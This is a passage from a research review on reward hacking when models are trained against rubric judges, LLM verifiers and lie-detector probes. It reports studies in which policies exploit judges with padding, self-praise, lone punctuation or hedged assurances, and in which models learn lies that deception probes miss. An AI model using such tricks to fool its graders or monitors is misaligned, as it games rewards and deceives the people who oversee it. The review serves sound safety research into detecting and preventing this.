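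Most of these errors resemble a false *done* or *repair* more than a missed lie. All the weights in Mahmoud and colleagues' training data were positive, and most criteria required the answer to include some particular content. A few were prohibitions, such as "does not fabricate any eligibility criteria", so a false yes meant a missed fabrication. In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, the share of prohibitions that the answers satisfied fell from 59% to 53%, while the share of content requirements they satisfied rose from 28% to 43%.

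In Yang and colleagues' runs, many criteria were generic, such as "well-organized", and recurred across prompts, so a single trick could satisfy them wherever they appeared. Late in training, answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every answer to the science prompts ran to the length limit.

### What a perfect judge would still miss

A judge's error is a wrong verdict on a criterion. A rubric gap is something important that no criterion mentions, so it remains even when every verdict is correct. Mahmoud and colleagues separated the two by changing the judge while keeping the rubric fixed, which reveals judge errors, and by removing the rubric while keeping the judges fixed, which reveals the rubric gap.

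The second comparison used the medical run with the stronger training judge. Panel judges with the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts, but similar judges without a rubric preferred the untrained model's on 78.4%. On a scale from 1 to 7, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10, conciseness by 2.91 and overall quality by 1.02. The average answer grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters.

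The rubric weights are a likely explanation. Criteria that reward the presence of content carried 90% of the total weight, and criteria against errors or unwanted content carried 9%. Listing the facts an answer should contain is much easier than listing all the ways it might mislead. Longer answers met more of the content criteria, but they also contained more false claims. Mahmoud and colleagues stress that these are correlations, and they did not run the obvious test of retraining with different weights.

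A better training judge also reduced this loss. In the science runs, overall quality judged without a rubric fell by 1.65 points after training against GPT-4o-mini and by 0.31 after training against GPT-OSS-120B. The model trained against GPT-OSS-120B still won only 37.6% of comparisons. The judge's errors therefore probably cause part of the loss, but some of it remains when most of those errors are gone.

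HealthBench scores alone would not have revealed the problem, because HealthBench also grades with a rubric. In the medical run with the stronger judge, scores rose by about ten points, yet judges without a rubric rated the trained model's answers to its prompts slightly worse overall than the untrained model's (4.41 against 4.64). The size of the rubric gap depends on what the judges without a rubric look for. Their instructions were to count false claims and mark down padding, and conciseness fell the most. Judges with other instructions, or patients, might give more weight to completeness.

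The refund specification has a similar gap because it permits the true but misleading reply about refunds taking thirty days. Training could make such replies more common even if every detector works correctly.

### Whether to trust the reference judges

The reference evaluators are also language models and could be wrong. Yang and colleagues reply that a fixed bias can't produce the pattern they found, in which the reference score falls while the other score rises. If the reference score is Q + b, where Q is true quality and b is the judge's constant bias, it can fall only when Q falls. A constant bias does change the size of the gap between the two scores, so they draw no conclusions from the size.

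That is correct but incomplete, because b may depend on the style of the answers, which training changes. If Claude Sonnet overlooks facts buried in very long answers, for example, b falls as the answers lengthen, which lowers the reference score even if Q stays the same. Yang and colleagues accept that their test can't rule out errors that change with the policy, but they point to the templates that came to dominate the answers, which do look like shortcuts. It also helps that Mahmoud and colleagues' three panel members come from different companies, and that HealthBench scores, graded by yet another model, peaked within 50 to 100 steps of the panel's. None of this rules out the influence of preferences that all current language models share.

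Mahmoud and colleagues compared the judges with medical and science experts using macro-F1, which balances accuracy on passes and fails and reaches 100 for perfect agreement. The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3. GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science, and GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 and 74.5. Because GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the experts about as well as the panel members did, it's hard to say which side is wrong when the panel rejects 15% to 28% of what GPT-OSS-120B newly accepts. The evidence against GPT-4o-mini is stronger, because it agrees less with the experts and its disagreements with the panel grow.

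The experts graded answers from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, neither of which was trained against these judges, so their labels show only how well the panel grades ordinary answers. The exploitation rate depends on how well the panel grades optimized answers, which could be tested directly with a few hundred expert labels on answers from late in training.

### Planted biases

Another way around the problem is to put a known flaw into the judge. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a system called CHERRL. It adds 0.5 to an ordinary judge's score whenever a second judge finds a chosen feature in the answer. The features were certain words, a polite or blessing tone, praise of the answer itself, and a fixed format. The system records this bonus separately, so researchers can tell exactly how much of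 the reward comes from the planted flaw.

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with each feature on two sets of prompts, one for instruction following (VerInstruct) and one for health (HealthBench). The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight runs, which are shown in the table. The exceptions were tone on VerInstruct and format on HealthBench, perhaps because answers with those features were too rare there for the policy to discover during training. Onset is the step at which the bonus and the share of high-scoring answers with the feature had both passed a threshold.

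| Prompts | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Onset | Benchmark score after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | words | 1.09 | 116 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | format | 0.86 | 301 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 23.7 |
| HealthBench | tone | 1.02 | 68 | 43.2 |
| HealthBench | words | 0.91 | 91 | 44.4 |
| HealthBench | self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 36.1 |

The odds ratio compares how often the feature appeared in good and bad answers during the first 60 steps. A ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in good answers. In both sets of prompts, a higher ratio went with an earlier onset. There were only six runs, but the pattern agrees with Moya and colleagues' analysis, in which a violation spreads when the changes that make correct outputs more likely also make the violation more likely. In the refund case, a reassuring tone probably accompanies good service,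 so training could amplify it early, long before anyone suspects that the judge rewards the tone itself.

Once the policy had found a feature, it usually adopted it quickly, but it was slower to adopt the format. When Wang and colleagues asked the untrained model for each feature, it produced the format 66% of the time and the others at least 95% of the time. A capable model would presumably not have this difficulty.

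The exploiting models did not always end up worse than before training. On an instruction-following benchmark, the model scored 31.7 before training, and all three exploiting models scored lower. A model trained without any bonus scored 33.3. On HealthBench, the score was 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without a bonus. Only the model that exploited self-praise scored below 42.8, while the models that exploited words or tone improved slightly.

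Qwen3.5-27B was both the ordinary judge and the one that looks for the feature, so the experiment can't show whether a stronger judge would narrow the gap, and the "clean" score has whatever biases the model already had. A bonus of 0.5 for a single surface feature is also cruder than most naturally occurring errors. Wang and colleagues tried bonuses from 0.3 to 1.0 in some settings. Larger bonuses made the onset earlier but didn't change the order of the features.

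### Warning signs without a reference judge

A developer may be unable to afford a panel of judges, or may have no better judge. Wang and colleagues built an agent, RHDA, that instead looks for reward hacking in the training log. It has access to the prompts, answers, rubrics and total score at each step, but not to the bonus or the clean score. It compares early and late answers, guesses what the shortcut is, writes code to count how often it appears, and narrows down the step at which the shortcut began.

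The best version found hacking in all six runs, and its estimate of when the hacking began was off by 20 steps on average. General coding agents based on Claude also raised an alarm in every run, with average errors from 45 to 70 steps. A monitor that examined the model's reasoning at a few fixed steps found nothing in three runs. Every run contained hacking, so the comparison doesn't measure false alarms. The shortcuts were visible in the text once someone compared enough answers, but a false statement about a refund may look the same as a true one.

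Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no judge at all. They put the rubric into the model's prompt, sample ten answers, and measure how much less probable the same model finds those answers without the rubric. If ℓ is the average log-probability per token, the self-internalization gap is

Δ = average of [ ℓ(answer | prompt) − ℓ(answer | prompt and rubric) ].

Δ is normally negative and approaches zero as the model learns to write without the rubric what it would write with the rubric in view. Within each of the four main runs, the correlation between Δ and the panel's score was between 0.91 and 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. The training judge's score peaked at or near the final checkpoint in every run, so it didn't help determine when to stop training.

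The signal brings in the wording of the criteria and the model's own interpretation of it, and it comes with no guarantee, so it doesn't contradict Moya and colleagues' proof that a training log can't reveal undetected errors with certainty. It works because the model could already meet the criteria before training. With the rubric in its prompt, even the untrained model scored 75% in medicine according to the panel, about twice the highest score reached by training against GPT-4o-mini without the rubric. A model that misinterprets *lie* in the same way as the judge would give no useful signal.

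### Dropping criteria at random

Yang and colleagues address this problem by ignoring a random part of each rubric at every training step. All 16 answers to a prompt are scored on the same reduced rubric, so their scores remain comparable. A trick that satisfies one criterion gets no reward whenever that criterion is left out.

Let δ_k be the difference between an answer's verdict on criterion k and the group's average verdict. With the full rubric, the answer's lead over the group is Σ w_k δ_k, before normalization. If each criterion drops out independently with probability f, the expected lead is (1 − f) Σ w_k δ_k and its variance is f(1 − f) Σ w_k² δ_k². At f = 0.5, an answer that leads by 10 points on one criterion and an answer that leads by 1 point on each of ten both have an expected lead of 5, but the standard deviation is 5 for the first and about 1.6 for the second. The training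 signal is therefore noisier when an advantage rests on a single criterion. Yang and colleagues offer this as intuition, not an established mechanism.

For the 8-billion-parameter model, dropping half the criteria raised the average reference score over steps 400 to 600 from 50.4% to 57.4% on the research questions and from 28.2% to 30.1% on the medical ones. On the research questions, the score still fell 16 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without dropout. Dropping 60% of the criteria was slightly worse than dropping none, and so was a method that shifts weight towards the criteria on which the answers differ most.

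Rubrics often contain near-duplicate criteria, so dropping one may leave a similar one in place. If r criteria repeat one requirement and each is dropped independently with probability f, the chance of dropping all of them is f^r, or 12.5% for r = 3 and f = 0.5. Dropping similar criteria as a block removes them all with probability f. In Yang and colleagues' comparisons, block dropout scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than independent dropout.

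Most of these settings had only one run each. The exception was the 4-billion-parameter model on medical prompts, where two runs with independent dropout averaged 26.2% and 23.1%, and two runs with blocks averaged 25.9% and 25.1%. The model without dropout averaged 23.2%. The medical gains are no larger than the variation between runs, so only the larger gains on research questions look fairly secure.

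Dropout also suits a weighted sum better than a reward machine. If the refund machine ignored *lie* in half of all episodes, an agent that lied would still earn the full reward in those episodes, even if the detector caught every lie. Yang and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, exempting criteria that a developer must never drop. These would surely include *harm* and *lie*, so dropout wouldn't protect either of them.

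### A model that judges itself

Some methods avoid using a separate judge by having the policy grade its own answers. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, using four Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and GPT-5 as the reference. Each answer receives one reward rather than a list of verdicts. In their main task, the reward concerns safety, so it is the closest equivalent to a *harm* proposition in these experiments.

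On ordinary prompts, three of the models improved over three rounds of training. The share of Llama-3.1-8B's answers that GPT-5 judged good rose from 89.9% to 92.2%. For the smallest model, Llama-3.2-3B, it fell from 88.6% to 45.4%. Zhu and colleagues then changed only the training prompts. Favouring questions on which the model's verdicts disagreed with GPT-5's brought Llama-3.2-3B down to 39.9%. Adding short preambles that made the model judge its own answers more favourably, without changing GPT-5's verdicts, brought it down to 32.1%. Both changes also badly damaged larger models that had been stable. These were deliberate attacks, but a shop doesn't choose its customers' messages, and a run of unusual complaints could have a milder form of the same effect.

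To find out how accurate the labels need to be, Zhu and colleagues corrupted or corrected some of Llama-3.1-8B's verdicts. The model's own verdicts matched GPT-5's 84.8% of the time. Correcting errors helped, and the model reached 95.6% good answers. At about 81% agreement it improved by only 0.3 points, and at 72% it lost 13.3 points. These thresholds are for one model on one task, and they were different for Llama-3.2-3B.

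Much of the damage came from changes to the judge. Because one network both answers and judges, an update that worsens its answers can also worsen its next round of verdicts. In a control experiment, Zhu and colleagues kept the original network as a frozen judge. At 72% initial agreement, answer quality fell by a further 12.8 points after the first round when the judge changed with the policy, and by 0.1 points when it was frozen. The result doesn't count against updated detectors in general, because developers normally refit those on fresh labels and this judge changed without any.

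Freezing the judge prevents it from drifting but doesn't correct its original mistakes. When Zhu and colleagues froze the judge to defend against the selected questions, Qwen-2.5-7B dropped from 86.6% to 79.1% in the first round and stayed there. Their own defence reached 81.7%. It estimates which directions of change in the network would alter the verdicts on 16 test answers, then halves each update's movement in those directions. For Llama-3.2-3B on ordinary prompts, it raised the final result from 45.4% to 84.4%, still below the model's starting 88.6%.

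## Adversarial inputs and tests of detectors before training

An adversarial input causes a detector to return the wrong label. An outside attacker can search for one by trying thousands of messages, but a policy in training usually comes across such inputs by sampling. It produces many replies, the detector accepts some bad ones, and training makes replies like those more common. A flaw that an attacker could find quickly may therefore never affect training, if the policy never produces the input. If the policy produces the input often, even a flaw that works only one time in five could come to dominate the policy's replies.

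A developer can measure both factors before training by giving the detector bad inputs and by sampling the starting policy.

### Judges that accept empty answers

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found the problem when a training run collapsed (*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*). A language-model judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, compared each policy answer with a reference answer and returned yes or no. The answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (words or parts of words), while the KL divergence from the starting policy surged. The policy had stopped solving problems and wrote only phrases that introduce a solution, and the judge kept accepting them.

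The team then gave a range of judges ten such responses, either short openings or bare punctuation and spaces, on five sets of questions. None of the ten contains an answer, so every acceptance is a false positive. The table lists each judge's false positive rates alongside its accuracy on VerifyBench, a public test with human labels.

| Judge | Accuracy on VerifyBench | Average false positive rate | Highest rate for one response on one question set |
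|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 92.5% | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 94.3% | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 94.2% | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 95.0% | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| OpenAI o1 | 95.7% | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Multi-sub RM | 95.0% | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Master-RM-7B | 94.5% | 0.1% | 2.9% |

Accuracy varies by about 3 points and the average false positive rate by about 80 points, so a developer who chose a judge by its accuracy would learn almost nothing about this flaw. The general-purpose models in the table are old, but some newer ones have similar flaws. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) reports that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepted a single punctuation mark as the answer to 84.7% of the paper's maths problems, while Qwen3.8-27B accepted no test pattern more than 1.5% of the time.

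The last judge in the table is Zhao and colleagues' remedy. They took 20,000 examples from an existing training set of 160,000, had GPT-4o-mini write a new solution for each, kept only the first sentence and labelled it wrong. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B on the old and new examples together. Multi-sub RM started from the same model but was trained on only the original 160,000 examples, so the new ones account for the drop from 1.1% to 0.1%. Most of the difference from the general-purpose models comes from ordinary training as a judge. The ten test responses did not appear in the new examples, but several are of the same kind, so the result is weak evidence about other kinds of flaw.

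Simpler remedies were less reliable. Asking the judge to reason first and taking a majority of five verdicts lowered the average rate for Qwen2.5-72B to 50.9%, but raised it for Qwen2.5-7B from 12.6% to 40.4%. Removing the question from the judge's prompt cut the larger model's rate from 87.6% to zero on school arithmetic, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on open-ended questions. A judge that decides whether *lie* applies still needs the context, because the same sentence can be true of one order and false of another.

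In the refund machine, a near-empty reply contains no lie, and the lie detector would be correct not to flag it. The agent would need a false positive only on *done*, so this collapse can happen only if a judge, rather than ordinary code, decides whether *done* is true.

### Combining acceptance with sampling

Lyu and colleagues tried to predict which flaw a policy would exploit first. For each pattern f, such as lone symbols or bare claims to be correct, they multiplied two rates measured before training:

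exposure = (how often the starting policy produces f) × (how often the judge accepts f).

Multiplying this by the number of responses per training step gives the expected number of rewarded responses of that kind per step. If the patterns cover every kind of violation without overlapping, their exposures add up to p, the rate of undetected violations before training.

Suppose the refund agent writes 256 replies per step, and its judge has two flaws. The judge accepts a certain odd string 90% of the time, but the agent produces it once in 10,000 replies. The judge accepts vague assurances only 20% of the time, but they make up 5% of replies.

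- Odd string: 256 × 0.0001 × 0.9 ≈ 0.02 rewarded replies per step, or one every 43 steps.
- Vague assurances: 256 × 0.05 × 0.2 ≈ 2.6 rewarded replies per step.

The assurances earn rewards about 110 times as often. An audit of the judge alone would rank the two flaws the other way round.

Counting rewards doesn't show whether training will reinforce a response, because Lyu and colleagues' training method, like the one in the rubric experiments, compares each response with others to the same prompt. If the judge accepts 10% of the agent's replies overall, a vague assurance does better than average and training reinforces it. At 30%, the assurance does worse than average, and training makes it rarer despite the 2.6 rewards per step.

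### Predictions and results

Lyu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on maths problems with whole-number answers, using 14 known patterns. Before training, they measured how often each judge accepted each pattern on 471 problems. On its own, the policy almost never produced these patterns, which appeared in 19 of 174,760 responses. Even a judge that accepted all 14 would have rewarded fewer than 0.03 such responses per step.

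The team therefore planted the patterns by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of them with each pattern. They rotated these shares across three random seeds, so that every pattern had each share once and its frequency didn't depend on how readily the judges accepted it. They then sampled each fine-tuned policy 4,000 times per set of problems to measure the frequencies for the exposure scores.

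Training lasted 300 steps, with 256 responses per step and only the judge's verdict as reward. An exact checker, which didn't affect training, tested 200 outputs every 10 steps. A pattern counted as exploited when the rate of wrong but accepted answers of that kind had risen by at least 5 percentage points in two consecutive tests. Of the 36 main runs, 24 used four core judges on hard and easy problems, 9 used three held-out judges on hard problems, and 3 had no planted patterns.

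Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 36 runs. The pattern exploited first had the highest exposure in all 12, the highest acceptance rate in six and the highest frequency in two. In five runs, it ranked highest on neither factor of exposure, acceptance rate or frequency. Five of the 12 runs used held-out judges. In those five, the pattern exploited first had the highest exposure every time and the highest acceptance rate three times.

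Exposure was only slightly better than acceptance at predicting whether a pattern would be exploited at all. On the core runs, exposure had an AUROC of 0.974, compared with 0.937 for acceptance and 0.847 for frequency. AUROC is the probability that a score ranks a random exploited pattern above a random unexploited one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Because the patterns were planted, their frequencies fell within a fairly narrow range. Acceptance alone would presumably do worse where some patterns are thousands of times rarer than others.

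The judge's ordinary accuracy predicted exploitation worse than chance, with a score of 0.379. One judge with 97.9% balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on right and wrong answers) was exploited in all three runs on hard problems, while the model it was built from, with 93.3%, was exploited in one. The more accurate judge accepted two of the patterns on more than 60% of problems.

In another test, the team planted only two patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the data. They chose pairs for which exposure and one of the two separate rates gave different predictions, and recorded each prediction before training. In all six runs, exposure correctly predicted which pattern would be exploited first. Exploitation always began within the predicted window, but earlier than the central estimate.

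The predictions failed in two cases. The lowest exposure at which the core judges were exploited was 1.92 rewarded responses per step. Using this as a threshold correctly predicted whether exploitation would occur in eight of the nine held-out runs. In the ninth, the judge had a pattern at 2.74 that the policy never exploited. The other failure was among four runs where a rule rejected one pattern, as a developer might do after finding a flaw. Exposure correctly predicted the next pattern in three of them. In the fourth, the judge accepted the predicted pattern 30% of the time, barely more than its overall acceptance rate of 26%, so the pattern had almost no advantage and never spread.

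Blocking the pattern that appeared first in the original run delayed exploitation by only 10 steps in one run and 20 in the other. A shop that bans one evasive phrase may delay exploitation just as briefly.

No run on easy problems led to exploitation, even at an exposure of 9.4. With eight responses per prompt and an overall acceptance rate of q, an accepted response gets a training weight of √(7(1 − q)/(8q)). The weight is about 1.9 when the judge accepts 20% of responses, roughly the rate on hard problems, and 0.7 when it accepts 64%, roughly the rate on easy ones. For the refund agent, the equivalent of a hard problem is a case that no truthful reply can close. A test set of routine cases would miss the conditions where the detector's flaws matter most.

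This is good evidence for the mechanism, but it comes from one small policy and 14 patterns that people already knew. The 12 exploited main runs began from only three fine-tuned policies, and planted patterns may not behave like habits that arise naturally. The patterns were also much easier to label than lies are, because a lone symbol is never the answer to a maths problem.

### Deception detectors on fixed test sets

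The best-known result for a probe comes from *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025), by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. They showed a model the same factual statements under instructions to be honest or dishonest, and trained a linear classifier on its activations to distinguish the two cases. At a threshold that flags 1% of ordinary chat replies, the classifier detected at least 96% of deceptive responses.

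In *Did you lie?*, a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) could reproduce that figure only by copying an apparent discrepancy in the released code. The code set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens, although the probe scores a whole reply by averaging its token scores. With the threshold set on whole replies, the true positive rate on the role-playing test fell from 96% to 73.2%.

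Results also depend heavily on the type of lie. *Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar et al., 2025) contains 72,863 lies and honest replies from four open models, divided into seven sets. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) tested probes on four of these sets using Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. The table gives AUROC for a standard probe at two depths in the network, and for a probe trained on half of each set and tested on the other half.

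| Type of lie | Standard probe, early layer | Standard probe, later layer | Probe trained on the same set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claiming a false identity, such as being human, on instruction | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Denying knowledge of the user's gender, after fine-tuning to hide it | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Choosing a wrong answer to a hazardous question | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.75–0.82 |
| Denying knowledge of a hazardous answer | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.94–0.95 |

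The activations evidently contain information about most of these lies, but a probe trained on other kinds of lies doesn't detect it. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, found the same on ten deception sets with the smaller Gemma 2 9B. A probe like Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' averaged 0.689 and ranged from 0.374 to 0.984, while probes trained on the same kind of lie they were tested on reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten sets. A shop could train a probe on the lies its agent tells now, but it can't collect examples of the lies the agent will learn during training before that training happens.

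An AUROC of 0.14 means that the probe usually ranks honest replies as more deceptive than lies. Lies about knowledge are hard to detect because an honest reply may use the same words. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) examines Llama-3.3-70B data in which 78 lies and 112 honest replies consist of the same sentence, a plain statement of not knowing the answer. A detector that reads only that sentence must give all 190 the same label. A refund agent that writes "I can't find your payment" creates the same problem, unless the detector can also see what the agent found.

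Some probes meant to detect lying have partly learned to detect disobedience. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) used questions where the correct answer breaks a formatting instruction and the wrong answer follows it. Nearly all the earlier probes it tested ranked the wrong answers as more truthful, including one trained on DolusChat, a large set of honest and dishonest replies, which scored 0.032. The one exception scored well on these questions, but its verdicts were reversed on other tests. If a shop tells its agent to reassure customers, a probe that partly detects disobedience may pass a reassuring lie and flag an honest refusal.

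Benchmark labels also contain errors, so a low score doesn't always mean the detector is wrong. Cooney and colleagues had a model check the Llama replies in the set of wrong answers to hazardous questions. The model disagreed with 34% of the labels that marked a reply as a lie.

The choice of threshold matters more for a reward machine than these averages suggest. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' 1% false positive rate applies to ordinary chat, and their detector may flag honest replies under pressure more often. Al Zami and colleagues set thresholds that flagged 1% of the honest replies in each test set. At those thresholds, none of their six detectors caught more than 47% of lies on any of the four models.

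At those rates, and if errors are independent, an honest refund agent gets through 20 steps without a false alarm 82% of the time, and an agent that tells one lie escapes detection 44% of the time. If the lie always closes the case and honesty closes it half the time, lying succeeds in 44% of cases and honesty in 41%, so training would favour lying even if the agent never found a blind spot in the detector.

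All of these benchmarks test for deception. *Harm* depends on the chosen default action, so a harm detector's accuracy figures would apply only to specifications with the same default.

### Errors that appear after the policy changes

Testing a detector before training can show that it makes certain errors and which of them the starting policy already triggers, but it can't rule out that the policy will learn to trigger others during training.

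In three of Lyu and colleagues' six runs with two planted patterns, a second pattern overtook the first and had replaced it by step 300. The second pattern's exposure before training was between 0.89 and 1.46 in these runs, lower than that of any pattern exploited first. At the start of training, a pattern can gain if the judge accepts it more often than the average response. Once the first pattern fills most of the samples, the average acceptance rate is close to that pattern's own, so only something the judge accepts more often can gain. In the refund example, the odd string that the judge accepts 90% of the time could later displace the vague assurances, as long as the agent still produced it occasionally.

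A sample also can't rule out rare patterns. If a pattern doesn't appear in 4,000 responses, its true frequency is below about 0.075%, with 95% confidence. At 256 responses per step, that allows up to 0.19 rewards per step, or 57 over 300 steps. In the main runs, patterns had collected between 234 and 804 rewards before exploitation registered. Over 3,000 steps, a pattern could collect 570 rewards, which is within that range, without becoming more frequent.

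Changing the policy can also weaken the detector. Cooney and colleagues fine-tuned models to hide a behaviour, such as deliberately doing badly on maths questions, and to deny it when asked. They kept only examples in which the model's written reasoning stated the truth. The table gives median balanced accuracy, where 0.5 is chance.

| Detector | Models prompted to lie | Models fine-tuned to lie |
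|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' type of probe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier using answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The team had refitted every detector to each fine-tuned model, so the drop didn't come from using outdated detectors. Some of it came from the type of lie, since the first and third detectors also did badly when a prompt told the original model to hide the user's gender. The second kept a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on that test, so fine-tuning probably caused much of its decline. A language-model judge that read the models' reasoning scored 0.82 on the fine-tuned models, but the examples favoured it because they included only lies that were visible in the reasoning.

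Nobody had trained these models to evade a detector. A developer could notice a decline in the detector's performance by repeating the tests on versions saved during training, but would need newly labelled lies from each version.

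## Experiments that train against deception and harm detectors

Cooney and colleagues tested fine-tuned models that lied but had not been trained to evade a detector. Several other studies have used a detector's verdicts in training, as the refund machine would. Some of the resulting models became more honest, while others lied in most of their replies and rarely set off the detector.

### A lie detector that labels the training data

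In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) trained models on DolusChat, a dataset of 65,000 examples they generated with several large language models. Each example contains facts about a situation, a user's question, a truthful reply and a deceptive one. In one example, an app's log records that the app recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful reply describes the incident, and the deceptive one denies it. A reply counts as deceptive if it directly contradicts the facts in the prompt. This definition is closer to the shop's simpler rule, which forbids statements that disagree with the ledger, than to the traditional definition of lying.

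The detector is a linear probe on the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Cundy and Gleave trained on 5% of the data. They then used it to label most of the rest. They assume that a developer has cheap reviewers, who prefer a lie if they don't recognize it, and expensive reviewers, who always recognize lies and reject them. Expensive reviewers see only what the detector flags. The rewards are

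- 2 for a lie that the detector misses,
- 1 for a truthful reply,
- −1 for a lie that the detector catches.

A developer would have a good reason to work this way. Suppose 10% of 120,000 replies are lies, and a detector trained on 300 known lies catches 80% of the others with a false positive rate of 5%. By Cundy and Gleave's formula, finding the 300 lies and reviewing every flagged reply takes 18,000 expensive checks. The same number of checks on random replies would catch only 15% of the lies, and the average reward for a lie would be 2 − 3 × 0.15 = 1.55, which is more than the reward for the truth. With the detector, the average reward for a lie is −0.4.

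These rewards reach the policy only indirectly, through simulated reviewers who choose between the two replies to each prompt. A reply with reward R wins with probability proportional to e^R, so a missed lie beats the truth 73% of the time. A caught lie should win 12% of the time by the same formula, although the paper's text gives 5%.

Cundy and Gleave used these choices in two ways. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on the fixed pairs of preferred and rejected replies. It is off-policy, meaning the policy learns from replies it didn't write. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is on-policy. A second network, the reward model, first learns from the pairs how to score any reply. The policy then learns from groups of eight of its own replies, scored against each other as in the rubric experiments. In both cases the detector is frozen, reads the original model's activations,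 and isn't used after the labelling.

With GRPO, the result depended sharply on the detector's true positive rate. When the detector caught more than about 90% of lies in the data, the policies were mostly honest. When it caught fewer than about 70% to 75%, more than 85% of their replies were deceptive, though the tipping point is nearer 60% in one passage of the appendix. DPO policies lied in fewer than 25% of replies at realistic true positive rates, and their deception rose gradually as the detector got worse. The judge was GPT-4o, which agreed with human labels 91% of the time.

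The original Llama model already lied in 22% of its replies, often because the prompt said that outsiders had taken control of the assistant and were forcing it to lie. So a DPO policy that lies 20% of the time is hardly more honest than the original. But with a detector that caught about 90% of lies, DPO brought the rate below 10%.

### Why the policies lied when lying should not have paid

If the detector has a true positive rate of t and misses lies at random, a lie earns on average

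2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t.

A random lie earns more than a truthful reply, which earns 1, only if t is below one third. At t = 70%, a random lie earns −0.1, so the GRPO policies should have learned to be honest if they couldn't tell which lies the detector would miss, but they still lied.

The most likely explanation is that the policies had learned to tell lies that the detector misses. Lying earns more reward than honesty whenever the detector catches less than a third of the policy's own lies, even if it catches 70% of the lies in the dataset. When Cundy and Gleave ran the training detector on the policies' lies, it missed the great majority of them, which directly supports this explanation.

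Some of these lies resemble the refund agent's vague assurances. In one test prompt, an exhibit about a company's environmental achievements is a fabrication, according to the virtual museum's records, and a visitor asks whether anyone has independently verified the achievements. The detector gave a plain "yes" a lie probability above 99.99%. One GRPO policy instead replied that the exhibit drew on publicly available reports and that no independent verification was required, and the detector gave that reply 0.06%. Cundy and Gleave also lowered the score to 7% by hand, by filling a false reply with words common in truthful ones, such as "unfortunately".

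Still, GRPO optimized against the reward model and not the detector, so errors in the reward model or the preference labels could have contributed. Noise in the labels can't explain much by itself. A lie has a 73% chance of winning if the detector misses it and a 12% chance if the detector catches it, so the simulated reviewers prefer lies overall only when the true positive rate is below about 38%.

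Errors in the reward model are harder to rule out as a cause of the lying. Cundy and Gleave tested a more accurate reward model, which learned from the exact rewards instead of the noisy choices. This should have reduced the lying if reward-model errors had caused it, but policies remained deceptive at higher detector true positive rates, up to about 75%, compared with about 60% for the ordinary reward model. Apparently the more accurate model learned better which lies the detector missed.

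The tipping point is still not fully understood. When the detector caught 88% of lies, the more accurate reward model identified 35% of the missed ones, and the policy lied about 25% of the time. When the detector caught 70%, the reward model identified 55% of the missed lies, and the policy lied about 90% of the time. Cundy and Gleave doubt that such a modest improvement could produce such a large jump by itself. GRPO may add to the effect, since it keeps reinforcing a type of reply while that type scores above average.

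The threshold of 70% to 75% may not hold for other datasets or models. It comes from one dataset, with as few as two training runs per setting. Cundy and Gleave expect larger models to need fewer examples to learn what a detector misses, but they found no clear trend among models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters.

### The strength of the KL penalty

GRPO maximizes the reward minus β times the KL divergence from a reference model, here the Llama model fine-tuned on the preferred replies. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, about 90% of replies were undetected lies when β was below 0.05, and raising β brought the deception rate towards zero. With a detector that caught about 90% of lies, β made much less difference, and β had no clear effect on DPO.

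At very low β, the lies became formulaic. At 0.001, every reply began with the same bracketed phrase about responding with caution, followed by "Initial reports suggest" and a few words from the prompt. Anyone reading a sample would notice this. At the default value of 0.1, the replies were varied and fluent, so the lies were much harder to spot.

A penalty of 0.1 is weak. The policy that maximizes the penalized reward multiplies the reference model's probability of each reply by e^(R/β), where R is the reward and β is the penalty, and then rescales. If the reward model were exact, an undetected lie would gain a factor of e^(1/0.1), or about 22,000, relative to a truthful reply. If 0.1% of the reference model's replies were undetected lies and the rest were truthful, 96% would be undetected lies after training to the optimum.

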